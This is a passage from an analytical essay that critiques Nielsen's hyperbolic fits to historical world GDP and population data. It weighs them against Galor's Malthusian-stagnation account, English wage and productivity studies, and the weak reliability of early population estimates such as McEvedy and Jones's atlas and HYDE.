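Nielsen's own regional fits include changes of path, two of them clear accelerations. The growth rates below come from Maddison's 2001 table, whose world totals differ from the 2003 ones by at most about 1 percent. The last column gives the changes Nielsen reports.

| Region | 1700–1820 | 1820–1870 | 1870–1913 | 1913–1950 | 1950–1973 | Change of path, according to Nielsen |
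|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 0.56 | 1.65 | 2.10 | 1.19 | 4.81 | Slower from about 1900 |
| Eastern Europe | 0.65 | 1.36 | 2.31 | 1.14 | 4.86 | Slower from about 1890 |
| Former USSR | 0.71 | 1.61 | 2.40 | 2.15 | 4.84 | Slower from about 1870 |
| Asia | 0.49 | 0.05 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 6.13 | Slightly faster from 1870 to 1940, faster from about 1950 |
| Africa | 0.20 | 0.52 | 1.40 | 2.69 | 4.45 | Faster from about 1820, slower from about 1950 |
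| Latin America | 0.67 | 1.37 | 3.48 | 3.43 | 5.33 | Slower from about 1870 |

Nielsen uses "slower" in an unusual sense, to mean slower than the fitted hyperbola. He puts Latin America on a slower path from 1870, but its growth rose after that date from 1.4 to 3.5 percent a year. Growth also rose in the former USSR after 1870 and in Africa after 1950, when he has those regions moving to slower paths. The hyperbola fitted to Latin America becomes infinite in 1910, so no real economy could have kept up with it. When Nielsen writes that Latin America was already moving to a slower trajectory at the time of Galor's supposed takeoff, readers may well think, wrongly, that its growth was slowing.

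Africa has the sharpest bend. Around 1820 its reciprocal line becomes 4.2 times steeper, and the growth rate on Nielsen's two curves jumps from 0.15 to 0.66 percent. Had the first curve continued, Africa's output in 1950 would have been 38 billion dollars, but Maddison's figure is 195 billion. Nielsen does not count this as a takeoff, because it led from growth to growth and came eighty years too early. He attributes it to colonisation, which in his view enriched settlers and their home countries while most Africans lived in misery. He may be right about who gained, but two of the three histories he cites cover periods that, according to their titles, begin in 1870 and 1876, about half a century after the break. Even if colonisation did cause the acceleration, that would not be a reason to leave it out.

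The speed-up in Asia after 1950 was larger still, but Nielsen calls it minor. Asian output almost quadrupled between 1950 and 1973, from 986 to 3,876 billion dollars, while his curve rises from 986 to 1,325 billion. Output in 1973 was therefore nearly three times the value on the curve, yet the gap is only 4 percent of the height of a reciprocal plot that starts in AD 1000. On a logarithmic chart covering four powers of ten, it would be 12 percent. Nielsen adds that the boost was temporary and that Asia is now returning to its old curve. That return is almost inevitable, because the curve becomes infinite in 2040 and any real economy must fall below it before then.

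### Whether any takeoff could pass

To satisfy Nielsen's definition, an economy would have to stagnate visibly and then begin to grow around 1750 or 1900, depending on the region.

Nielsen's dates are the easier part of his argument to dispute. For less developed regions he tests 1900 as the takeoff date, though he quotes Galor as saying that some countries took off well into the twentieth century. Galor now writes that much of the world began the transition only in the second half of the twentieth century. Asia's acceleration after 1950 fits this later date, and it fails Nielsen's test only because Asia had already been growing.

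Nielsen gives no precise threshold for stagnation. In *Scientifically unacceptable concept of the Epoch of Malthusian Stagnation* (2013), he takes the term to mean growth that is chaotic and slow, if there is any. In the paper on growth rates, he says that stagnation should produce an unstable trajectory, and that a steady increase without signs of randomness is growth, however slow. But Maddison's early figures are 500 years or more apart, so they cannot show famines or good times lasting a few decades, and a smooth line through them is not evidence of steady growth. Nielsen concedes that the gaps prevent a detailed analysis before 1500, but still concludes that Africa's output has not stagnated at any time since AD 1.

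Asia in the nineteenth century comes closest in these figures to stagnation followed by growth. Its output rose by less than 3 percent in the fifty years after 1820, partly because China's fell by 17 percent, and then grew by about 1 percent a year. Nielsen does not count this as a takeoff, because it came before 1900 and led, in his view, from one hyperbola to another. He may be right to exclude it, since a fall and recovery in China is not what Galor means by an escape from the Malthusian trap. But the case shows that an economy can barely grow for fifty years and still count as "growth to growth".

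A takeoff could in principle pass Nielsen's test, but only if total output were flat or visibly erratic in centuries with good records and then rose steadily from about the right year. An economy that behaved exactly as Galor's theory describes would fail, because in that theory population and total output grow throughout the Malthusian regime and only income per person stays flat. Its takeoff would be a change from slow to fast growth in output, which Nielsen's second step excludes. Failing the test is therefore not evidence against Galor's theory.

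Totals still matter, because Galor also says that spikes in population growth marked the escape from the trap. Nielsen can reasonably check that claim against total population, provided that his test allows for a change from slow growth to fast.

Nielsen also argues that the Malthusian trap could not have existed. Malthus remarked that among warlike peoples, new generations quickly replaced those killed by war and famine. Nielsen infers from this a "replacement mechanism" that repairs such losses and makes stagnation impossible. In a Malthusian model, however, this recovery is part of the trap, as it was in England after the Black Death.

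### The Industrial Revolution

Nielsen's last conclusion, that the Industrial Revolution had no effect on the path of growth, would not follow even if the line were perfectly straight. To stay on his curve, the growth rate of world GDP had to rise from 0.66 percent in 1820 to 1.7 percent in 1913. Steam power, railways and factories may have made that possible. Without them, output might have dropped below the curve a century before it did, and a curve fitted to actual output cannot show whether it would have. Nielsen finds the result surprising, and suggests that some unknown and much stronger force controlled growth before, during and after the Industrial Revolution. He does not say what it was. Kremer's loop between population and technology would also explain the growth, and the new machines would be part of that loop.

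He also argues that a single straight line implies a single mechanism, since nobody can say where on the line one regime ends and another begins. This is a good objection to inferring three regimes from the curve of total output. But different mechanisms can produce adjacent parts of the same line, just as different regions supplied the growth of the world total at different times.

In Western Europe, where Nielsen expects the strongest effect, the figures are less smooth than he says. Annual output growth there tripled from 0.56 percent in 1700–1820 to 1.65 percent in 1820–1870, while growth on his curve for the region doubled from 0.62 to 1.24 percent. Output moved from 9 percent below the curve in 1820 to 11 percent above it in 1870. Errors in the estimates could account for these modest gaps, but a takeoff would produce a shift in the same direction. The 1870 gap is about 1 percent of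 the height of a reciprocal plot that starts in 1500.

Yakovenko attributes the bend in his population plot to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels. This is doubtful because he dates the bend to 1693, almost seventy years before 1760, the year Nielsen and many others give for the start of the Industrial Revolution.

According to Maddison's 2001 table, the output of the United Kingdom grew by 0.6 percent a year in the seventeenth century, 1.0 percent between 1700 and 1820, and 2.0 percent between 1820 and 1870. An economic historian would call this a takeoff. But output grew so much that the growth rate rose less than in proportion to it, so the plot of its reciprocal bends upward. By Nielsen's method, Britain therefore moved to a slower trajectory during the Industrial Revolution, even though its growth rate doubled in the same decades.

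## Income per person: what stagnation was supposed to mean

Nielsen's straight lines describe total output and total population, but Malthusian stagnation is a claim about income per person. The theory predicts that both totals will grow when technology improves, so their growth is not evidence against it.

### Growing totals with constant incomes

The model in Ashraf and Galor's study of early populations shows why better technology has no lasting effect on income. Each person has a single parent, and parents spend a fixed share of their income on raising children. Population holds steady when each parent raises exactly one child, which happens at this income:

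long-run income = cost of raising a child / share of income spent on children

If a child costs $100 and parents spend a quarter of their income on children, long-run income is $400 per person, because at that income each parent raises one child and the population is stable. If better technology lifts income to $480, each parent raises 1.2 children, and the population grows until income is back at $400. Long-run income depends only on the cost of a child and the share of income spent on children, so in the long run technology changes only the number of people.

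Kremer derived his hyperbola by assuming that income per person stays constant. Nielsen's curve for 1400 to 1950 puts world population at 350 million in 1400 and 777 million in 1750. If everyone had produced $500 a year throughout, world output would have risen from $175 billion to $389 billion along a hyperbola. Its reciprocal plot would be a straight line, which Nielsen would read as proof that there was no stagnation, even though income per person had not risen. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) also points out that world GDP would have grown hyperbolically even with a constant surplus per person, because population did.

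Hyperbolic growth in a total cannot confirm stagnation either, because income per person may rise or fall while the total stays on its curve. Ashraf and Galor note that Kremer took the effect of technology on population as given and did not test whether technology left income per person unchanged.

### Dividing one hyperbola by another

Nielsen's reply treats income per person as the ratio of two hyperbolas, GDP and population. In *Unified Growth Theory Contradicted by the GDP/cap Data*, Nielsen (2015) divided one invented hyperbola by another, with singularities in 2045 and 2090. The ratio stays almost level for centuries and then climbs almost vertically, much like a chart of historical income. Its growth rate rises smoothly, so no date marks a takeoff. In *Mathematical analysis of historical income per capita distributions*, Nielsen (2016) compared such ratios with Maddison's figures for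 the world and six regions, and concluded that none of them shows stagnation or a takeoff.

His constants allow a check of what the ratio implies. Dividing his GDP curve, which has its singularity in 1972, by Nielsen's population curve for 1400 to 1950, which has its singularity in 2037, gives

income per person = $524 × (2037 − year)/(1972 − year)

In 1400 the singularities are 637 and 572 years away, so the fraction is 1.11 and income is about $584. In 1750 they are 287 and 222 years away, so the fraction is 1.29 and income is $678. In 1950 they are 87 and 22 years away, and income is about $2,070. On Nielsen's own curves, income therefore rises by 16 percent in 350 years and then triples in 200. His paper on income instead uses the population curve for 1000 to 1950, which has its singularity in 2056. With that curve, income rises by 20 percent by 1750 and then reaches about three and a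 half times its 1750 level by 1950.

The formula also has a floor of $524, which income approaches further back in time as the fraction gets closer to 1. With the other population curve the floor is $441, almost exactly the subsistence level of $440 that Golosovsky uses. Nielsen is right that this income always rises, but for most of history it rises so slowly that it stays close to a fixed level. Around 1747 its growth rate first reaches 0.1 percent a year, at which income doubles in about 700 years, and around 1918 it reaches 1 percent.

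Nielsen calls the long flat stretch and the steep climb "purely mathematical properties" of dividing two hyperbolas. But income per person rises only if GDP's singularity comes before population's. If both fell in the same year, income would be constant, and if population's came first, income would fall. The economic question is why output grew faster than population, and by how much at different times.

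The next table compares growth in income per person along these curves with growth in Maddison's 2003 tables.

| Period | Maddison's tables (percent a year) | Nielsen's curves (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1700 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 1870–1913 | 1.30 | 0.58 |
| 1913–1950 | 0.88 | 1.72 |

In Maddison's figures, income per person grows almost eight times as fast after 1820 as before, while on the curves its growth rate a little more than doubles. This apparent evidence for the takeoff that Nielsen denies depends heavily on Maddison's estimate of income in 1820. If income that year was 10 percent higher than he thought, the growth rate in his figures also only a little more than doubled. The gap in 1913, when income was 38 percent above the curve, is harder to dismiss. Nielsen calls it a "minor disturbance" because it was temporary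 and did not follow stagnation.

A ratio of this kind must also grow faster and faster until its singularity. Roodman points out that income per person in the United States has instead grown at a remarkably steady rate, averaging 1.7 percent a year since 1820. Steady growth in a leading economy fits Galor's idea of a separate modern regime better than it fits Nielsen's single curve.

### A dispute over a word, and one over a mechanism

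Part of this disagreement is about the word "stagnation". Both sides accept that income per person grew very slowly for centuries and much faster later. Ashraf and Galor (2008), in an early version of their study, described population growth before industry as minuscule by modern standards and income growth as possibly slower still. They still called this stagnation. Nielsen counts any steady increase as growth, however slow.

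The two meanings of stagnation lead to different conclusions about Africa. Nielsen's curves for Africa before about 1820 have their singularity in 2343 for population and in 2473 for GDP. Because the GDP singularity comes later, income per person falls, from about $466 in AD 1 to $394 in 1820. Nielsen counts this period as growth, not Malthusian stagnation, because total population and total GDP were both rising. On his later curves, income per person doubles between 1840 and 1950, to about $940. He calls this a "dramatic takeoff" but not an escape from a trap, again because the totals had already been rising.

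The disagreement about mechanism matters more. Galor holds that population growth absorbed most of the gains from better technology but later stopped doing so. Nielsen holds that a single mechanism produced the whole curve. A smooth ratio of GDP to population is consistent with both views, because income per person can also rise slowly in a Malthusian economy, as it does in Kremer's fuller model. A better test would compare places or periods in which technology, population and income changed by different amounts.

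In *The unresolved mystery of the great divergence is solved*, Nielsen (2016) extends his argument to the "great divergence", the widening of the income gap between the West and most other regions after about 1800. He argues that income in every region turned from nearly level to nearly vertical, that the regions follow similar paths at different levels of development, and that Galor created the divergence by joining a few points with straight lines. Galor's charts are crude, but similar-looking curves can still move apart, and the income gap widens on Nielsen's own curves. They show income per person in Western Europe rising from 1.7 times that of Asia in 1500 to 3.8 times in 1900, and from 2.1 to 5.3 times that of Africa over the same period.

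### Technology, population density and income

Ashraf and Galor tested the mechanism by comparing countries. They used the number of years since a country's people took up farming as a measure of its technology, reasoning that early farmers had a head start in writing, metalworking and city life. Because some hidden advantage might have led to both early farming and dense settlement, they also predicted the date of farming from the number of local wild plants and animals that people could domesticate.

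Across 147 countries in 1500, those with a 1 percent longer history of farming had about 1.1 percent more people per square kilometre. The figure was 2.1 percent with the predicted dates for the start of farming, which were available for 96 countries. Technology therefore had a large effect on population, as the theory requires.

Income estimates for 1500 covered only 31 of these countries. Among them, a 1 percent longer farming history was associated with 1.3 percent higher population density but only 0.16 percent higher income per person. Land that was 1 percent more productive was associated with 0.58 percent higher density and 0.04 percent higher income per person. Neither effect on income was statistically distinguishable from zero. The comparisons for AD 1 and 1000 gave similar results.

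Such a small sample cannot show that the effect on income was exactly zero. The margin of error for the 0.16 percent estimate runs from about −0.1 to 0.4 percent. When Ashraf and Galor gave more populous countries more weight, the effect in AD 1000 was 0.14 percent and weakly significant. Even an effect of 0.4 percent would be only about a third of the effect on density, so most of the benefit would still have gone into larger populations. The income figures are Maddison's, and he may have filled gaps in the record by assuming a Malthusian world. He said he had not, and Ashraf and Galor reran the comparison in ways meant to reduce the problem.

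The economist Jason Collins reports in *Using the Malthusian model to measure technology* that Ashraf and Galor also observe that preindustrial times could be very dynamic even though incomes stagnated, because population growth hid the effect of new technology. Nielsen's rising totals reflect the same dynamism. However, the comparison ends in 1500, so it supports the existence of a Malthusian mechanism but doesn't show how suddenly it weakened.

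### English income since 1270

England's unusually long records show income per person rising before industrialization. *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2010) estimates annual GDP from the economy's output and divides it by population. It finds that English income per person grew by 0.20 percent a year between 1270 and 1700, enough to more than double over the period. Maddison's world figures give a much lower rate, about 0.04 percent a year, for 1500 to 1700. For 1700 to 1870, the paper puts British growth at 0.48 percent a year. Working backwards from modern incomes, it concludes that people in the late Middle Ages lived well above "bare bones subsistence".

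In the later book, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2015) reject the description of these centuries as Malthusian stagnation and argue that modern growth built on a persistent upward trend. Maddison had reached a similar view of Western Europe. On this evidence, growth accelerated around 1700 to a little over twice its earlier rate, rather than starting suddenly from zero. However, averages over 430 and 170 years can mask a sharper change within either period.

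Growth before 1700 was also uneven. Broadberry and colleagues found that it was strongest during the Black Death crisis and in the second half of the seventeenth century. Malthus's theory predicts the first episode, but it also predicts that income will fall back as population recovers. In 1740 England's population was about 6 million, roughly its level before the plague by Galor's figures, but income per person was still at least twice what it had been in 1270.

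Using wages, rents and returns on capital, the economic historian Gregory Clark reached a quite different result. In his series, English productivity (output for a given amount of land, labour and capital) was no higher in the middle of the nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. But annual income can diverge from day wages if people work more or fewer days. By one estimate, working days fell sharply after the Black Death, recovered by the early seventeenth century and then rose far above their old level, so a worker's yearly income could have grown faster than the daily wage after 1600.

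### When English productivity began to grow

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, separated the effects of population and productivity on English wages from 1250 to 1870. The economists used the Black Death to measure how strongly population affects wages. From wages and population in the 1340s and 1360s, they calculated that a 1 percent fall in population raised wages by about 0.7 percent. They could then treat any other lasting change in wages as a change in productivity. In the simplest version of their model, for small percentage changes,

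change in productivity = change in wages + 0.7 × change in population

English wages rose while plagues halved the population and fell as it recovered. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in the meantime, the same number of people would have earned more. This is the kind of large, long fluctuation, set off by disease, that Nielsen requires as evidence of stagnation but does not find in Maddison's widely spaced totals.

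During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together, which requires higher productivity. Estimates of how much productivity growth accelerated after 1800 depend on what else the model includes. The table gives Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates for three versions of the model.

| Version of the model | Before 1600 (percent per decade) | 1600 to about 1800 (percent per decade) | From 1810 (percent per decade) |
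|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 | 4 | 19 |
| Capital added | 0 | 3 | 16 |
| Capital added, and land becoming less important after 1760 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The economists prefer the last version. Before steam power, energy came largely from firewood and from animals that needed fodder, so more energy required more land. Coal reduced this dependence on land. They estimate that a 1 percent increase in land raised output by 0.54 percent before the Industrial Revolution, but by 0.29 percent in 1860. They therefore attribute much of the faster growth in output to this structural change in the economy, which leaves a smaller role for productivity.

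Even at the lower figure of 5 percent, the Industrial Revolution is just as much of a break. Wages fall when population grows because land is scarce, so an economy that depends less on land has a weaker Malthusian trap. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that, with productivity growing by 6 percent a decade, wages would eventually reach four times their no-growth level if land mattered as much as it did before industry, and 19 times if it mattered only as much as in 1860. Wages would take a very long time to reach these levels, but the comparison shows how much coal changed the long-run prospects.

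The study gives only a rough idea of how sudden the changes were. Its most likely date for the start of growth is 1600, but in the simple version the chance that growth began before 1640 is only 60 percent. The economists chose the later date, 1810, in advance to represent the Industrial Revolution, and let the average growth rate jump then. Their estimates show that productivity grew faster after 1810 than before, but not whether the acceleration took one decade or several.

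English data also cannot rule out very slow, accelerating growth before 1600. Kremer's world population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply productivity growth of about 0.4 percent a decade, which is well within the margin of error around the English estimate of zero.

From 1730 to 1800, English wages fell slightly while productivity grew, because fast population growth pushed them down. The population rose from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. So for part of the Industrial Revolution, total output and population rose quickly while a building worker's daily wage did not, which the totals alone don't show.

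Yet population responded slowly to income. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that doubling income raised population growth by only about 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. After a plague, population took more than a century to recover half of its loss. Their main estimate is so uncertain that the response could be zero, but they find a clear positive effect when they allow for changes in working days.

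Weak population growth allows long periods of prosperity, such as those in ancient Greece, Song China and the Dutch golden age. The economic historian Karl Gunnar Persson and others have used such episodes as evidence against the Malthusian model. Bouscasse and colleagues reply that these episodes can occur in their version of the model. Productivity growth of 3 percent a decade, sustained for centuries, can double wages even when land is as important as it was before industry. If growth then stops, wages fall back over several more centuries. Bouscasse and colleagues thus keep the Malthusian mechanism but give up the idea that preindustrial income always stayed near subsistence. This makes the mechanism harder to test, because a slow rise in income over two or three centuries could be either a temporary golden age or the beginning of modern growth.

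## How far the early figures can be trusted

England has records of wages and population from as early as the thirteenth century, but few countries held a modern census before the nineteenth. Hyperbolas that start in AD 1 or 10,000 BC therefore depend on estimates that a handful of compilers made from very little evidence and often took from one another. On a reciprocal plot, these least certain figures also have the most influence on the fitted line.

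### The atlas behind the population figures

Most of the early population figures go back to Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 *Atlas of World Population History*. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who also wrote historical atlases for general readers. In *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, Newberry traces who borrowed from whom. Kremer took most of his figures from the atlas. Maddison drew on it heavily for the years before 1500, and so did the compilers of HYDE, a database of historical population and land use. McEvedy and Jones had themselves relied on older work, especially Russell's 1948 estimates. Jean-Noël Biraben produced another widely used series, but wrote that he had neither the means nor the time to look for new evidence. He drew a curve through the published figures for each country and extended it into the past.

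McEvedy and Jones based their population estimates for before 10,000 BC partly on how densely gorillas live today. Kremer instead used a 1960 *Scientific American* article by Edward Deevey, who later called his treatment of the subject "not very professional".

Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined how McEvedy and Jones arrived at the numbers in their atlas. They assured readers that they "haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." They acknowledged finding "almost no data" for Germany before the late Middle Ages and "really nothing" for the Maghreb before the nineteenth century, yet they gave figures for both.

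Where McEvedy and Jones had a census, they worked backwards from it. Elsewhere they often assumed that similar countries had grown at similar rates. In their figures, Afghanistan has half of Iran's population at every date before 1900, and Kenya and Uganda have identical populations until 1800. Of the 82 countries with figures for both AD 1 and AD 1000, 35 percent have a population that exactly doubles between those dates. For some places, McEvedy and Jones judged how many people the local economy could have supported.

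They also believed that world population had grown at a steady rate until the late Middle Ages, and they defended their low total for AD 1 by arguing that it fitted better on an "exponentially rising curve". Caldwell and Schindlmayr (2002), in *Historical Population Estimates*, call this reasoning a "dangerous circularity". Some of the smoothness that Nielsen treats as evidence against stagnation therefore comes from the compilers' assumptions. However, exponential growth has a constant rate, so assuming it does not explain why the growth rate rises in their figures.

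Guinnane argues that nobody knows the true figures for most countries, though a Long Now Foundation article about Guinnane's paper calls the atlas's data wrong. England is one of the few places where the atlas can be checked, because the historians E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield reconstructed its population from estimates of births and deaths. For England and Wales, the atlas has growth of 0.32 percent a year in 1600–1650, 0.26 percent in 1650–1700 and 0.10 percent in 1700–1750. Wrigley and Schofield's rates are 0.5, −0.07 and 0.26 percent. The atlas therefore shows steady growth in 1650–1700, where their reconstruction shows a slight decline. Even in a well-documented country, estimates of this kind can hide the fluctuations that Nielsen expects under stagnation.

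Maddison changed 23 percent of the atlas's country figures for AD 1000 and 40 percent of those for 1500, and he doubled its estimate of Peru's population in 1000. For Africa he preferred the atlas to earlier estimates because its authors had "assumed a more dynamic growth process". As Guinnane points out, neither Maddison nor they had independent evidence about the African economy.

Ashraf and Galor's comparison of countries, which supports the Malthusian mechanism, also depends on the atlas. If McEvedy and Jones gave denser populations to places with more advanced farming because they expected to find them there, the data would show a link between technology and density even if none existed. The atlas also reports many small countries only as part of a region, and Ashraf and Galor gave every country in such a region the same density, which added observations but no information. When Guinnane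 dropped these countries, the main effect remained statistically significant, but its size changed greatly. The direction of their result is therefore more trustworthy than the figures of 1.1 or 2.1 percent.

The figures after 1650 have a similar history. Caldwell and Schindlmayr attribute the consensus on them largely to Walter Willcox, whose estimates later scholars modified and the United Nations endorsed. Willcox particularly wanted to show that population grew in the seventeenth century, as evidence that European expansion affected the whole world. Caldwell and Schindlmayr think this aim probably distorted his results.

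### World GDP as a second population series

Almost nobody recorded output before 1500. The archaeologist Kohler and his co-authors noted in 2026 that there are no documents on income and wealth for prehistory, and that they are almost as scarce for the literate societies of the ancient world. Economists therefore estimate early GDP by multiplying population by an assumed income per person.

Before 1600, Maddison's tables give world figures only for AD 1, 1000 and 1500. The economist J. Bradford De Long described Maddison's model as holding income per person constant near subsistence before 1500. That slightly exaggerates, since world income per person in the 2003 tables rises from $436 in 1000 to $566 in 1500. Between AD 1 and 1000, however, it changes by only 2 percent, so GDP grows almost in proportion to population. Between 1000 and 1500, population growth accounts for about two thirds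 of the growth in GDP.

De Long's own series, from 1998, goes back to one million BC. Newberry explains that De Long compared Kremer's population figures with Maddison's income figures for the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, then used the relationship to calculate earlier income from population. If the population figure for 5000 BC is wrong, the income figure is therefore wrong too, and GDP contains both errors. Roodman lists two later studies that fitted hyperbolas to De Long's figures, and Hanson also relied mainly on the same figures. Newberry rates one version of the series as the best available for income per person, though there are few alternatives.

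A hyperbola fitted to early GDP therefore adds very little evidence to one fitted to early population. Maddison and De Long had to assume much of the early income data, so the flat line for world income before 1500 is also weak evidence for the standard account that incomes stagnated. English wages are better evidence because they come from records of what employers paid.

Nielsen's GDP curve covers the years 1000 to 1955 but has no figures between 1000 and 1500. HYDE puts world population in AD 1000 at 323 million, a fifth more than Maddison's 268 million. At Maddison's income per person, the higher population would raise GDP that year from 117 to 141 billion dollars and lower the AD 1000 point on the reciprocal plot by 17 percent. A straight line through the points for 1000 and 1500 reaches zero in about 1947 with Maddison's population figure and in about 2157 with HYDE's. Nielsen's fit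 would move less because it also uses later points, but the medieval part of his line depends heavily on a single guess, the figure for AD 1000.

### Agreement between estimates

Nielsen describes the population data since AD 1 as "of exceptionally good quality" because independent estimates lie within 10 percent of their average between AD 400 and 1850, and within 1.5 percent after that. For AD 200 he has two estimates, each 15 percent from their average. He regards the figures before AD 1 as less accurate and less consistent.

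Agreement between estimates is good evidence of accuracy only if they are independent. If one scholar guesses 250 million and four others adjust his guess by a few percent, all five will agree closely even if the true figure was 400 million. Guinnane reports that McEvedy and Jones attributed their agreement with earlier world totals largely to how they made their estimates. Nielsen notes that his two compilations use virtually the same primary sources.

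The agreement is also weaker than he claims. The U.S. Census Bureau's table, one of his two compilations, has estimates for 1750 from 629 to 961 million. Both extremes come from one source, which gives a low and a high figure. The other estimates, between 700 and 805 million, fit his 10 percent. But for 1900 the estimates range from 1,600 to 1,710 million even without that source, more than twice the spread he allows.

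*Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017) describes version 3.2 of HYDE and gives its error ranges. They narrow from 95 percent either side of the estimate in 10,000 BC to 75 percent in AD 1, 50 percent in 850 and 25 percent in 1700.

| Year | HYDE estimate (millions) | Other published estimates (millions) | HYDE's error range (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
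| 1 | 232 | 170–330 | 58–406 |
| 500 | 253 | 190 | 101–406 |
| 1700 | 592 | 410–680 | 444–740 |
| 1900 | 1,643 | 1,571–1,710 | 1,561–1,725 |

The published estimates for 1700 alone extend 25 percent either side of their midpoint, well beyond Nielsen's limit. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues based their ranges partly on such disagreements and partly on their own judgement, and deliberately made them wide, so the ranges are not statistical confidence intervals. They do show that the researchers have little confidence in their database's early figures, though they consider the resulting growth rates plausible.

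Nielsen's line falls from 5.2 to 2.8 between AD 500 and 1200 on the reciprocal plot, with population in billions. HYDE's range for AD 500 runs from 2.5 to 9.9 on the same scale, a width about three times the line's fall. If every early figure were too low by the same percentage, the growth rates between them would still be right, but nothing guarantees that the errors in AD 1, 500 and 1000 are alike.

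Kremer's and Maddison's population series share a source but disagree about growth. Kremer estimates 170 million people in AD 1 and growth of about 0.04 percent a year over the next millennium, while Maddison estimates 231 million and 0.015 percent. HYDE's range includes both Maddison's figure and the 129 million on Nielsen's curve, so the population peak that Nielsen sees around AD 1 may just be an error in the estimate.

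### A wrong figure for AD 1

A single mistake in AD 1 can decide whether growth seems to have sped up or slowed down afterwards. The average growth rate between two dates is

growth rate = ln(later population / earlier population) / number of years

where ln is the natural logarithm. HYDE has 4.4 million people in 10,000 BC, 232 million in AD 1 and 592 million in 1700. The table shows what happens if the middle figure is wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction and the other two are right.

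| Population in AD 1 (millions) | Growth from 10,000 BC to AD 1 (percent a year) | Growth from AD 1 to 1700 (percent a year) | Second rate divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 (HYDE divided by 1.5) | 0.036 | 0.079 | 2.2 |
| 232 (HYDE) | 0.040 | 0.055 | 1.4 |
| 348 (HYDE times 1.5) | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0.7 |

With the lowest figure, the growth rate more than doubles after AD 1, while with the highest it falls by almost a third. An error in the figure has little effect on the earlier rate because it is spread over 10,000 years. The later period is less than a fifth as long, so its rate changes about six times as much. The error also moves the two rates in opposite directions, which makes the difference between them larger. Both figures lie well inside HYDE's range and only a little outside the range of published estimates.

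The scale exponent is just as hard to determine. An exponential curve (B = 0) through HYDE's figures for 10,000 BC and 1700 gives 291 million people in AD 1. A quadratic hyperbola (B = 1/2) through the same two figures gives 92 million, and a simple hyperbola (B = 1) gives 29 million. HYDE's range for AD 1, 58 to 406 million, includes the first two estimates, so it allows for either steady or accelerating growth.

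The simple hyperbola does not fit, however. Even if the population in 10,000 BC was 8.9 million, the highest figure that Klein Goldewijk and colleagues allow, it would give only about 56 million in AD 1. These data are poor, but they still count against a single simple hyperbola for the whole period since 10,000 BC, as does Nielsen's need for three separate lines.

### Garfinkel's review and the archaeological record

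Garfinkel reports in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), a review, that as far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Nielsen's first hyperbola covers nearly the same period.

Garfinkel also estimated the scale exponent using population figures from 10,000 BC to 1700. His interval estimate runs from about −0.2 to 0.5, which is consistent with plain exponential growth but not with a simple hyperbola. When he gave longer time intervals more weight, as Kremer had done in one of his regressions, the exponent was above zero for most end dates. But that result came mainly from one time interval, 10,000 to 5000 BC, for which the figures are especially doubtful. Garfinkel did not rely much on any of these estimates because he considered many of the underlying numbers little better than guesses.

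He had more confidence in archaeological data, which do not depend on what a compiler believes about the economy. Larger populations leave more bones, charcoal and other remains, which archaeologists can date by measuring how much of their radioactive carbon has decayed. They can then estimate how a region's population changed by counting the remains from each period and adjusting the counts because older material is more likely to have disappeared.

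In most of the published graphs Garfinkel looked at, population rises steeply for a while and then levels off or declines. Archaeologists often connect the rise with the beginning of intensive agriculture in the region. Average growth over the few thousand years around such a rise was often about as fast as the usual estimates for AD 1 to 1500. If these estimates are right, the growth rate did not rise steadily with population in the intervening millennia. Garfinkel judged the best of these data to be "at least weakly in tension" with hyperbolic growth. But he worked from published graphs and summary statistics and did not run his own statistical tests.

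Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied to the review that he did not trust the radiocarbon counts, because the amount of material each person leaves behind may change when people change how they live and what they make. The objection is serious because the steepest rises tend to coincide with the spread of intensive farming, when ways of life were changing most. Christiano had not studied the method in depth, but Garfinkel conceded part of the point and put the chance that the counts are almost useless for this purpose at about one in three. Newberry adds that the archaeological record can support estimates for particular regions and times but is too patchy for world totals over many millennia.

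Christiano accepted the other half of the review, agreeing that the population estimate for AD 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5 or more. An error that size is enough to remove the apparent acceleration between the periods before and after that date. But he drew a narrower conclusion than Garfinkel, arguing that bad data remove one data point in favour of continuous acceleration and should make everyone less certain. They don't favour sudden jumps, because a jump would be equally hard to see in them. Discarding the figures for AD 1 to 1500 also removes some of the evidence against a smooth curve.

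This reply is convincing about the early figures. Garfinkel himself concluded that we are in "a state of significant ignorance" about growth before modern times, though he thought a single change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend. Nielsen's claim that growth was hyperbolic for 89 percent of the past 12,000 years needs much better data than anyone has.

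Some early populations are better documented than others. Ancient China and Rome held censuses, as Roodman notes in his essay for Open Philanthropy, and Christiano thought China's population series was the only one in the review that could count as evidence on its own. But even as late as the 1970s, Garfinkel recalls, estimates of the country's population at the time differed by up to 15 percent.

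He is nevertheless fairly confident that world population grew much faster between 1500 and 1800 than between 1200 and 1500, although the exact path within those centuries is uncertain. Nielsen's line for 1400 to 1950 therefore has much better support than his two lines for earlier periods, at least as a description of accelerating growth.

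## One smooth curve or several jumps: testing the rival descriptions

If growth followed a hyperbola, its acceleration after 1500 continued an old trend, but several curves that include a break with the past fit the figures at least as well. Choosing between them requires a test that a wrong curve could fail.

### Why a close fit proves little

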